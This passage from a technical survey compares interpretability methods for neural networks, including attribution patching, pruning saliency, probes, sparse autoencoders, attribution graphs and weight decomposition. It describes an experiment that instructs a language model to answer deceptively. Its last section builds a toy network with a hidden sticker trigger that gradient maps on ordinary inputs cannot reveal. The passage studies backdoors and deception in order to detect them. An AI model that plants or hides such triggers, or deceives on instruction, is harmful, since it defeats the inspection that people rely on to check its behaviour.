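The estimate assumes that the output responds to the swapped activation in a straight line. For F it does, since F's output is the sum of its hidden activations. Adding a second hidden layer breaks the assumption. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ for F's hidden activations, take the earlier network

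$$K=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-3).$$

At (2, 1), the output is 5 and the derivative with respect to $u_1$ is 2. If we replace $u_1=3$ with 1, its value at the input (0, 1), the gradient estimate is a drop of 4. The output falls by only 3, to 2, because the last unit switches off halfway through the change. Averaging the gradient over the swap gives 1.5 instead of 2, which makes the estimate exact. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a widely used variant that averages gradients between the two prompts' embeddings for the same reason.

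Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. If an attention weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and the swap moves $s$ from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. Extrapolating from the gradient at $s=6$ gives a fall of only 0.02. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them.

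Gradient estimates can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by a tenth, the estimated total is only 0.01. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, so that the two effects don't cancel in every estimate. They then run exact patching on the components with the largest estimates. This removes false positives, but they may never check a component whose estimate is far too small.

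Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\text{higher-order terms},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect, $\delta=a'-a$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. One more backward pass gives the first term, which they add to the estimate. If the swap is large, they split it into several steps and correct each one. The correction needs smooth functions, so it would do nothing for K, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

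Errors in this table are averaged over the five attention heads with the largest true effects and shown as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
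| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on the names task if the steps are small enough, but it leaves most of the error on factual recall. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the second-order term to the original estimate to flag estimates that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked the head with the seventh-largest true effect 27th. The ratio flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

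Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates exactly. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For factual completion, corrections learned on some prompts cut the error of average effects on others by 75% to 79%.

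The two kinds of patching can agree well in one model and poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares them in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of these models, $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation between their results was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed the direction named in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but the measured effect was negative.

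### Scoring weights for deletion

Researchers gave weights saliency scores long before pixel maps became popular. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), define a weight's saliency as the change in training error from deleting it. Testing every weight this way would take too long, so they expand the error $E$ around the trained weights $u$:

$$\delta E=\sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i+\tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j+\cdots$$

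The $g_i$ are first derivatives of the error and the $h_{ij}$ second derivatives. After training has converged, the first derivatives are close to zero, so the gradient itself is useless here. Le Cun and colleagues also drop the cross terms and everything beyond second order. Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta u_k=-u_k$, which leaves

$$s_k=\tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2.$$

The researchers tried this on a network for handwritten digits with 2,578 free parameters. The sum of the saliencies predicted the increase in error well until about 800 parameters, roughly 30%, had been deleted. With retraining, the researchers could delete about 1,500 (60%) with almost no change in performance. In an earlier version with 10,000 parameters, charts of the saliencies showed that whole groups of parameters were expendable. After the researchers removed the second-to-last layer, the network misclassified slightly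 fewer test digits.

Dropping the cross terms can make predictions badly wrong when weights compensate for each other. Take a model with error $E=\tfrac12(u_1+u_2-1)^2$ and trained weights $u_1=5$ and $u_2=-4$. The saliencies are 12.5 and 8, and each equals the increase in error from deleting that weight alone. Their sum predicts an increase of 20.5 for deleting both, but the true increase is 0.5. Deleting $u_1$ does not increase the error at all if $u_2$ can move to 1. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) uses all the second derivatives and reports that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

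Pruning methods for language models still use this approach. *ROSE* (2026) describes SparseGPT as an adaptation of Hassibi and Stork's method that tries to preserve the output of each layer in turn. *Less is MoE* (2026) explains that SparseGPT and another method, Wanda, replace the second derivatives of the loss with statistics of the layer's inputs. Such a score measures a weight's effect on its own layer, which may not change the model's answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) keeps the score tied to the loss by approximating the second derivatives with the optimiser's averages of squared gradients, which takes little compute.

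### Scoring weights for mistakes

Pruning scores concern the whole training set. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, instead score parameters for a single image that the network has misclassified. Their parameter-space saliency map starts with the size of the loss gradient for every parameter, using the image's true label, and averages these sizes within each convolutional filter:

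$$s(x,y)_k=\frac1{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x,y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|,$$

where $\alpha_k$ lists the parameters of filter $k$. Early filters have large gradients on almost every image, so the researchers subtract each filter's average over the validation set and divide by its standard deviation. A high score then means that the gradient is unusually large for that filter.

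The scores were tested on ResNet-50 by switching off filters for every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set. Removing the 100 most salient filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Removing about 30 of the most salient filters corrected 12% of the images, the highest share for any number removed. The scores therefore identify filters that support the wrong answer, but removing those filters usually doesn't correct it.

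In another test, Levin and colleagues took one training step on a single misclassified image and updated only its most salient filters. Updating 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as updating the whole network. That alone is weak evidence, because updating the filters with large gradients should reduce the loss most. More tellingly, the same step also corrected more images with similar saliency profiles, drawn from a separate test set, when it updated salient filters than when it updated random ones.

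This approach helped explain why ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a great white shark as a killer whale with 78% confidence. The researchers used weight scores to find the ten most salient filters, then computed an input map of the pixels that most affected them. The map highlighted a seal and a boat. When the researchers masked both, the network preferred "great white shark" by 44% to 24%.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradients to choose which weights of a language model to train. With its reasoning mode on, the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B usually repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, and it solved only 15.4% of 500 mathematics problems. Syed scored each weight by adding up the size of its loss gradient over the model's own correct answers, then trained only the highest-scoring weights. Training 1,398 of the model's 873 million parameters this way raised accuracy to 42.9%,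 compared with 16.3% for the same number of random weights. When Syed trained 139,750 weights, random ones worked about as well as chosen ones, so the scores matter only when very few weights are trained.

### Effect, content and combination

These scores can settle which components affect a given output, relative to a given baseline and subject to the errors above. Exact patching can confirm the answer. They do not show what a component represents. Consider

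$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\,x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,x_1),$$

which is a functional copy of G. At (2, 1) its hidden units have activations and scores of 3 and 1, exactly like F's, and its input gradient is also (2, 0). But F's hidden activations together determine $x_2$, and these two contain no information about it. The weight scores would separate the networks, though only for someone who already knew what the inputs meant. In a deep layer, the inputs are themselves hidden activations.

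Researchers use other methods to find out what high-scoring units and weights do. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter with high conductance across several images, looked at which parts of the photographs it picked out, and concluded that it responds to glare. Syed found that 64% of the 1,398 weights read from four hidden channels. The scores did not show why, but measuring the channels' activations showed that they are almost constant. Because the model has no biases, changing the weights on a constant channel effectively adds one. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of an edit limited to those channels.

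Scores for single components also don't show how the components combine. Suppose two hidden units both have activation 1 and the output is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u_1-u_2)$. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either unit is set to zero, but falls to 0 if both are. Activation times gradient, and even exact patching of one unit at a time, give both units a score of zero. Conductance from a zero baseline gives each unit ½, but it gives the same scores for the output $\tfrac12u_1+\tfrac12u_2$, where setting either unit to zero halves the output.

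Syed's edit behaves somewhat like this. The weights in the four channels alone let the model finish its reasoning in about 60 of 500 answers, the remaining weights alone in about 65, and both together in about 340.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account of $n$ components could require testing all $2^n$ subsets, and learns a ranking instead. At each training step, the method keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, replaces the others with activations from a contrasting input and adjusts the ranking to preserve the output. This ranking scored 5.6 on a benchmark for locating circuits, ahead of 1.95 for the next entry. It differed from the results of weaker gradient methods mainly on the feed-forward blocks, and much less on attention heads. The researchers also rank weight changes from fine-tuning by their effect on a behaviour.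 Because the method tests components in groups, it can capture some interactions, but it still gives each component a single score.

A high score also doesn't reliably show where to intervene. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that gradients, exact interventions and deletion all located factual recall in the same early-to-middle layers of two models, LLaDA and Dream. Editing LLaDA worked best in the layers identified by exact interventions, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for Dream was only 0.33, and edits also worked well across many other layers. At least two different edits also remedy Qwen3.5-0.8B's repetition. Syed's weights are concentrated in the first three layers, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had earlier made an edit without gradients that changed only layers 15 and 19. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model solved 52.1% of the problems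 with Astra's edit, 45.7% with Syed's, and 62.2% with Astra's edit combined with a half-strength version of Syed's larger one.

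## Methods that read internal representations

The scores in the previous section measure how much a hidden unit or weight affects the output, but they don't show what it represents. To study representation, researchers compare activations with known properties of the inputs, search the activations for recurring patterns, or split the weights into simpler parts. All these methods need white-box access.

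### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input from one layer's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls Alain and Bengio's 2017 work an early influential example. They trained linear classifiers on different layers to measure how easily task-relevant information could be recovered at each depth.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations $a$ of one layer, and fits weights $p$ and a constant $q$ so that $p\cdot a+q$ predicts the label. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. The fitted $p$ gives a direction in the space of activations.

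For the network $F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the probe needs no training. Where $x_1$ exceeds $|x_2|$, the hidden activations are $u_1=x_1+x_2$ and $u_2=x_1-x_2$, so a probe with weights (½, −½) recovers $x_2$ exactly. It returns 1 at (2, 1) and −1 at (2, −1), although the saliency map gives $x_2$ a score of zero at both points. In $G(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, the only hidden activation is 2 at both points, so no probe could distinguish them. Saliency maps therefore miss information that a layer represents but that does not affect the output.

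The same example shows why a probe's success is not evidence that the network uses the information the probe recovers. The probe recovers $x_2$ perfectly in this region, but F's output is $u_1+u_2$, which equals $2x_1$ here and so does not depend on $x_2$. Changing the activations at (2, 1) from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 1.5 changes the probe's answer from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the output at 4.

F does use $x_2$ on other inputs. At (1, 2), for example, its output is $x_1+x_2=3$. The probe also fails at this input, because the activations are 3 and 0, and half their difference is 1.5 rather than 2. Whether a network represents or uses a piece of information can therefore depend on which inputs a researcher considers.

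Both kinds of mismatch occur in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at image patches containing objects affected the predicted count, even though a probe could barely recover the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count accurately from those patches, but their activations no longer affected the prediction. The middle-layer result is plausible because a patch can contribute to the total count without encoding it.

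### When the probe does the work

A probe can also succeed because it has learned to compute the answer itself. If a probe for F may use squares, it can calculate

$$\tfrac14\big(u_1^2-u_2^2\big)=x_1x_2,$$

although nothing in F multiplies the two inputs. The multiplication happens entirely in the probe.

Restricting probes to linear functions reduces this problem but does not remove it. Two active units with random weights almost always determine both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a linear probe would recover $x_2$ from an untrained network too. A probe's accuracy is more informative if the same probe does much worse on an untrained network or on arbitrary labels. Another check, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* attributes to Voita and Titov, measures how hard it is to reach that accuracy, for example by how much training data the probe needs. If the layer already contains the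 answer in a simple form, a few examples should be enough.

A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent. The same survey describes an experiment in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Researchers therefore face a tradeoff, because a more flexible probe finds more information but also performs more of the computation itself.

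### Feature visualisation and unit labels

Before probes became common, researchers often tried to describe units one at a time. Feature visualisation starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels along the gradient of a chosen unit's activation until the image strongly activates the unit. For a first-layer unit, the input of a given length that activates it most points along its weight vector. For F's first unit, the method would therefore return a multiple of (1, 1), which matches the unit's incoming weights up to scale. In deeper layers, the image still activates the unit but no longer gives its weights.

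In unit labelling, researchers instead record which real inputs activate a unit and name the unit after what those inputs have in common. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that manual inspection of recurrent language networks found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

Labelling individual units would miss $x_2$ in F, because one unit responds to $x_1+x_2$ and the other to $x_1-x_2$, and only their difference isolates $x_2$. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a unit's selectivity for a concept poorly predicts how important the unit is for the task, and that feature visualisations can show compelling structure that is only weakly connected to the computation.

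### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions in activation space instead of individual units. The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once.

The autoencoder is a second network, which learns to reproduce a layer's activation vector $a$ from a short list of features:

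$$s=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}a+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\mathrm{dec}}s+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $a$ into feature strengths $s$, and the function $\sigma$ makes most of them zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_j s_j,$$

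or keeps only the $k$ largest strengths in place of the penalty. No labels are necessary. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature and gives it a name.

The usual tests measure how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction explains, how well a feature's name predicts when it will be active, and whether changing a feature changes the model's answers as expected. With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can compare the learned directions with them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs the two sets one to one, so a single learned direction cannot be matched to several features.

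F's hidden layer shows how two different dictionaries can explain the same activations. At (2, 1) the activation vector is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In one dictionary, the features are the two hidden units. The other has features whose strengths are $x_1$ and $x_2$, plus an extra direction (−1, 1) for negative values of $x_2$, because strengths cannot be negative. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation in the region exactly, using at most two features for each.

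The sparsity penalty favours the dictionary whose strengths have the smaller sum. With every direction scaled to length 1, the strengths add up to $2x_1$ in the dictionary of units and $\sqrt2\,(x_1+|x_2|)$ in the dictionary of $x_1$ and $x_2$. At $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 1)$ these sums are 4 and 4.24, which favours the units. At $(2, 0.5)$ they are 4 and 3.54, which favours $x_1$ and $x_2$. The favoured dictionary therefore depends on the data, even though the network is the same.

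### How well sparse autoencoders recover features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The autoencoders matched the data in number of features and level of sparsity.

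When every feature was equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic setting, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

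Real activations come without known features, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. One baseline kept its feature directions at their random starting values, another kept its encoder weights there, and a third could move its directions only slightly. On activations from Gemma and Llama language models, the baselines came close to the trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Baselines | Trained autoencoders |
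|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is a serious problem for the standard tests, though the baselines are less random than they may appear. In all three, some of the weights trained freely. The third also let each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to its starting value.

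Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 to measure how much the learned features depend on the random start. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and a different random start. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

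Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones to allow for their rarity. Their labels also described surface details, such as a particular word fragment, more often than the stable features' labels did. The individual directions changed from run to run but together covered much the same subspace, which suggests that each run divides a shared region differently, as the two dictionaries for F do. A claim about the subspace might therefore be reliable even if a claim about one of its features is not.

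Any part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct remains unlabelled. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts this reconstruction error among the general limits of post hoc methods, since the autoencoder only approximates the activations that the model uses.

### Interventions on activations

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the activations during a run and let the remaining layers compute from the changed values. They can set a component to zero, replace it with its average or its value from another prompt, or add or subtract a chosen direction. They then measure how the output changes. Attribution patching, from the previous section, only estimates such changes.

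Swapping F's activations of 3 and 1 at (2, 1) gives its activations at (2, −1). This changes the probe's prediction from 1 to −1 but leaves the network's output at 4, so the output does not depend on which of these two values of $x_2$ the activations encode. Adding 1 to both activations raises the output to 6, so the network uses their sum.

The result can depend on the replacement value. At (2, 1), setting F's second hidden unit to zero lowers the output from 4 to 3. If the unit's average over the dataset is 1, setting it to that average leaves the output at 4. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that averages are less likely than zeros to create activations that never occur in normal operation. However, a test that uses the average measures only the unit's departure from that average.

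Removing a component can also underestimate its importance if other parts of the network do the same job or compensate for its loss. Kadem and Zheng describe tests that removed each of the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT in turn and found that most contributed little. Some of these heads may be unimportant, but others may have duplicates. Hu and colleagues add that later components can partly compensate for a missing head, and that the amount of compensation varies between inputs.

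Even a clear effect does not establish what a component does. The functional copy of G from the previous section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\,x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,x_1)$, has hidden activations of 3 and 1 at (2, 1), like F. Removing its first unit lowers the output by 3, as in F. But if F's first unit computes $x_1+x_2$, removing it at (2, −1) should lower the output by only 1, while removing the copy's first unit should still lower it by 3. Hu and colleagues recommend interventions like this, which test predictions that follow from one proposed role but not from the alternatives.

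### Testing a probe by intervention

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe, a sparse autoencoder and interventions in one experiment. The researchers instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They applied a linear probe for truth to the activations at layer 20, and used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to split both the activations and the probe's direction into parts.

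The researchers ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. They then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings, 16 features | 13% |
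| High in both rankings, 54 features | 27% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's output the most, by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. Many features that strongly affect the probe therefore have little effect on the answer.

Part of this contrast follows from the design, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for the model's sensitivity to them. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked the features on half of the statements and intervened on the other half. The shared features do not simply control honesty, since 86 of the 90 answers that changed in one test went from "True" to "False" and the model's accuracy did not improve.

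The probe's direction alone was misleading because a feature can align closely with it but rarely be active. The probe was more informative when the researchers also considered how active each feature was. A set of 16 features chosen this way changed 17.6% of the answers.

### Attribution graphs

The methods so far describe one layer or component at a time. An attribution graph traces how features in different layers lead to one output on one prompt. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which applied it to an 18-layer language model. It proceeds in five steps:

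1. Train transcoders for the model's feed-forward blocks, the layers that process each token separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but learns to predict a block's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that block and all later ones.
2. On the chosen prompt, replace every block with its transcoder and add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
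3. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt, so that the route from one feature to the next is linear.
4. Compute the strength of every connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$.
5. Delete weak nodes and connections, then group and name the remaining features by hand.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the fourth step:

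$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total linear weight along the routes between them. This is activation times gradient again, and it is exact here because step 3 made the model linear. The connections into a feature add up to its value before its activation function.

The substitute model reproduces the original's output exactly on the chosen prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms guarantee this match by absorbing everything the transcoders miss, however much that is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

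A better test measures how much influence bypasses the error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the output from the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the share of connections, weighted by importance, that start at a feature or token rather than an error term. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) computed both scores on 100 prompts. Its new transcoder, which lets the layers share a budget of 360 active features per token, scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. A version with a fixed share for each layer scored 0.577 and 0.894. Even in the better graphs, about 38% of the influence from input to output passes through unexplained error terms.

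### When the graph describes the substitute

Even a graph with perfect scores may not show what the original model does. Suppose someone trains a transcoder to imitate F on data where $x_1$ exceeds $|x_2|$. One feature, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, gives the right output on all of this data, so there is no error term and both scores are 1. The graph has one path, from $x_1$ through that feature to the output. This graph describes G correctly, but it contains neither F's two hidden units nor their information about $x_2$.

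The difference appears at inputs outside the region, such as (1, 2). There the transcoder gives 2 and F gives 3, so the graph needs an error term of 1. If that term stays at 1 when the input changes to (1, 3), the substitute still gives 3, but F gives 4. Researchers can look for such failures by making the same change to a feature in the substitute and the original, then comparing the effects.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that transcoders can learn to rely on the conditions they were trained under. They replaced all four feed-forward blocks of a small language model with transcoders trained to preserve its final predictions. The prediction loss rose by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when it received activations that already contained the earlier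 transcoders' errors. Other transcoders, trained with these errors present, did badly without them, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. The experiment does not show that transcoders trained in the more common way, to match their own block's output, are equally fragile.

The graph also leaves out everything that step 3 holds fixed. It can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that all attribution graphs, including their own, show how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input but not the function that relates the two, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

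### Splitting the weights into parts

Weight decomposition works on the original parameters, so it needs no substitute for the model's layers. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and a small remainder:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^\top+\Delta.$$

Each part detects one direction $V_c$ in the incoming activations and adds a multiple of $U_c$ to the layer's output. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns.

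The method has to find parts that the model needs on few inputs. A second network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every part at every token. The researchers then run the model with each part multiplied by a number between $g$ and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays intact and a part with importance 0 can shrink or vanish. Training rewards low importances but penalises any change in the model's predictions. In some runs the multipliers are random, and in others an optimiser searches for the ones that change the predictions most. Another penalty discourages parts that combine unrelated functions.

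F's first-layer weights can be split by input coordinate:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part carries $x_1$ to the hidden units and the second carries $x_2$. Multiplying the second part by $m$ at (2, 1) gives hidden activations of $2+m$ and $2-m$, so the output is 4 for every $m$ between 0 and 1, and the part has zero importance there. At (1, 2), removing it lowers the output from 3 to 2, so it is necessary. The decomposition thus includes the weights that represent $x_2$ and shows where the output depends on them, while neither the saliency map nor the probe could do both alone.

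The matrix can also be split by hidden unit, with one part for each row. If all the data lie where $x_1$ exceeds $|x_2|$, F needs one part per input in the split by coordinate and two in the split by unit. If the data are spread evenly over F's four linear regions, F needs an average of 1.5 parts per input in the split by coordinate and 1 in the split by unit, so here too which split is preferred depends partly on the data.

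### Results from a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, and training used about 10,000 of them. Each token needed 205 parts on average. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, compared with 2.84 when the less important parts had random multipliers and 2.94 when only the parts of nonzero importance were kept. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the increase is larger than it may look.

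The number of weight parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. By contrast, in 57% of cases, a feature from a small per-layer transcoder matched more than one feature in a larger one, which suggests that the larger transcoder had split it. The corresponding figure for weight parts was 2.7%.

Many parts had recognisable roles. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, the model gave a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two parts of the feed-forward weights reduced this to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions towards other closing symbols. Some parts also spanned several components of the architecture. For example, attention to recent tokens depended heavily on one pair of parts spread across several attention heads, so studying heads one at a time would have revealed only pieces of the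 mechanism.

The hardest test searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary parts to remove. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions had a divergence of 0.83 from the original's (zero means identical). After 320 steps it was 40.2, so removing some combinations of these parts severely distorts the predictions. A graph of only 14 parts still predicted the closing bracket when everything else was absent, but failed completely when an optimiser chose how much of the other parts to restore. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their decomposition less robust than it should be, though they do not think complete robustness is desirable, since an optimiser can exploit tiny interactions that never matter in practice.

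The parts are not very reproducible either. The researchers repeated the training with different random starts and matched each direction to its nearest counterpart:

| Learned directions | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Weight parts, $U_c$ | 0.48 |
| Weight parts, $V_c$ | 0.52 |
| Weight parts before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |

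Transcoders trained, like the weight parts, on the final predictions scored only 0.35 to 0.44, so the type of training explains at least some of the gap. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions. If so, two runs could produce different parts without either being wrong, but no single set would be the network's true components.

### The methods side by side

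| Method | Access needed | Object described | Scope | Test of correctness | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input saliency | Query or white-box, depending on the method | Effect of each input part on an output | One input | Alter the highlighted parts; randomise the weights | Misses represented information that the output does not use |
| Linear probe | One layer's activations, and labels | Information that a linear function can recover | One layer, over a dataset | New inputs; arbitrary labels; an untrained network | Does not show use; may learn the task itself |
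| Feature visualisation and unit labels | Activations, and gradients for visualisation | What excites a unit | One unit, over many inputs | Activity on new inputs; removal of the unit | Misses information spread over several units |
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer's activations | Directions of which few are active at once | One layer, over a dataset | Reconstruction; known features; repeated training | Features vary between runs; part of the activation stays unexplained |
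| Activation intervention | Ability to change activations during a run | Effect of a component on the output | One input, or an average over many | Random controls; predictions for new inputs | Other components compensate; an effect does not reveal a role |
| Attribution graph | Weights and activations, and trained transcoders | Paths between features | One input | Influence that avoids error terms; interventions on the original | Describes a substitute model |
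| Weight decomposition | Weights and activations | Parts of the weight matrices | Whole model, with the parts needed for each input | Removal of unneeded parts in any combination; repeated training | Parts vary between runs; some removals still break the model |

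## Comparisons on networks with known hidden contents

Methods for studying the inside of a trained network are hard to check because usually nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to rely on a shortcut they chose or to respond to a hidden trigger, then testing whether a method helps its user find that shortcut or trigger.

Checking saliency maps against a network whose hidden contents are known is a better test of what the maps reveal than asking whether they look sensible. A map that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog looks sensible, but the network may have used the grass instead. If researchers trained the network to use only the grass, they know that the map is wrong.

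A map can mark only what the input contains, so the results depend heavily on which inputs the user gets. Take the network F from earlier sections and add a trigger:

$$T(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-0.5).$$

Suppose $x_3$ is 0 on every ordinary input and 1 when someone has put a certain sticker on the image. At (2, 1, 0) the output is 4 and the gradient is (2, 0, 0), as if the network had no trigger. At (2, 1, 1) the output is 9 and the gradient is (2, 0, 10), so the map marks the sticker clearly. Gradient maps and hidden activations from ordinary inputs would not reveal the trigger, however many the user collected, because the unit that detects the sticker is inactive on all of those inputs. To find it, the user needs either the weights or an input with the sticker.

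### Debugging tests

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, using images with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them as a shortcut.

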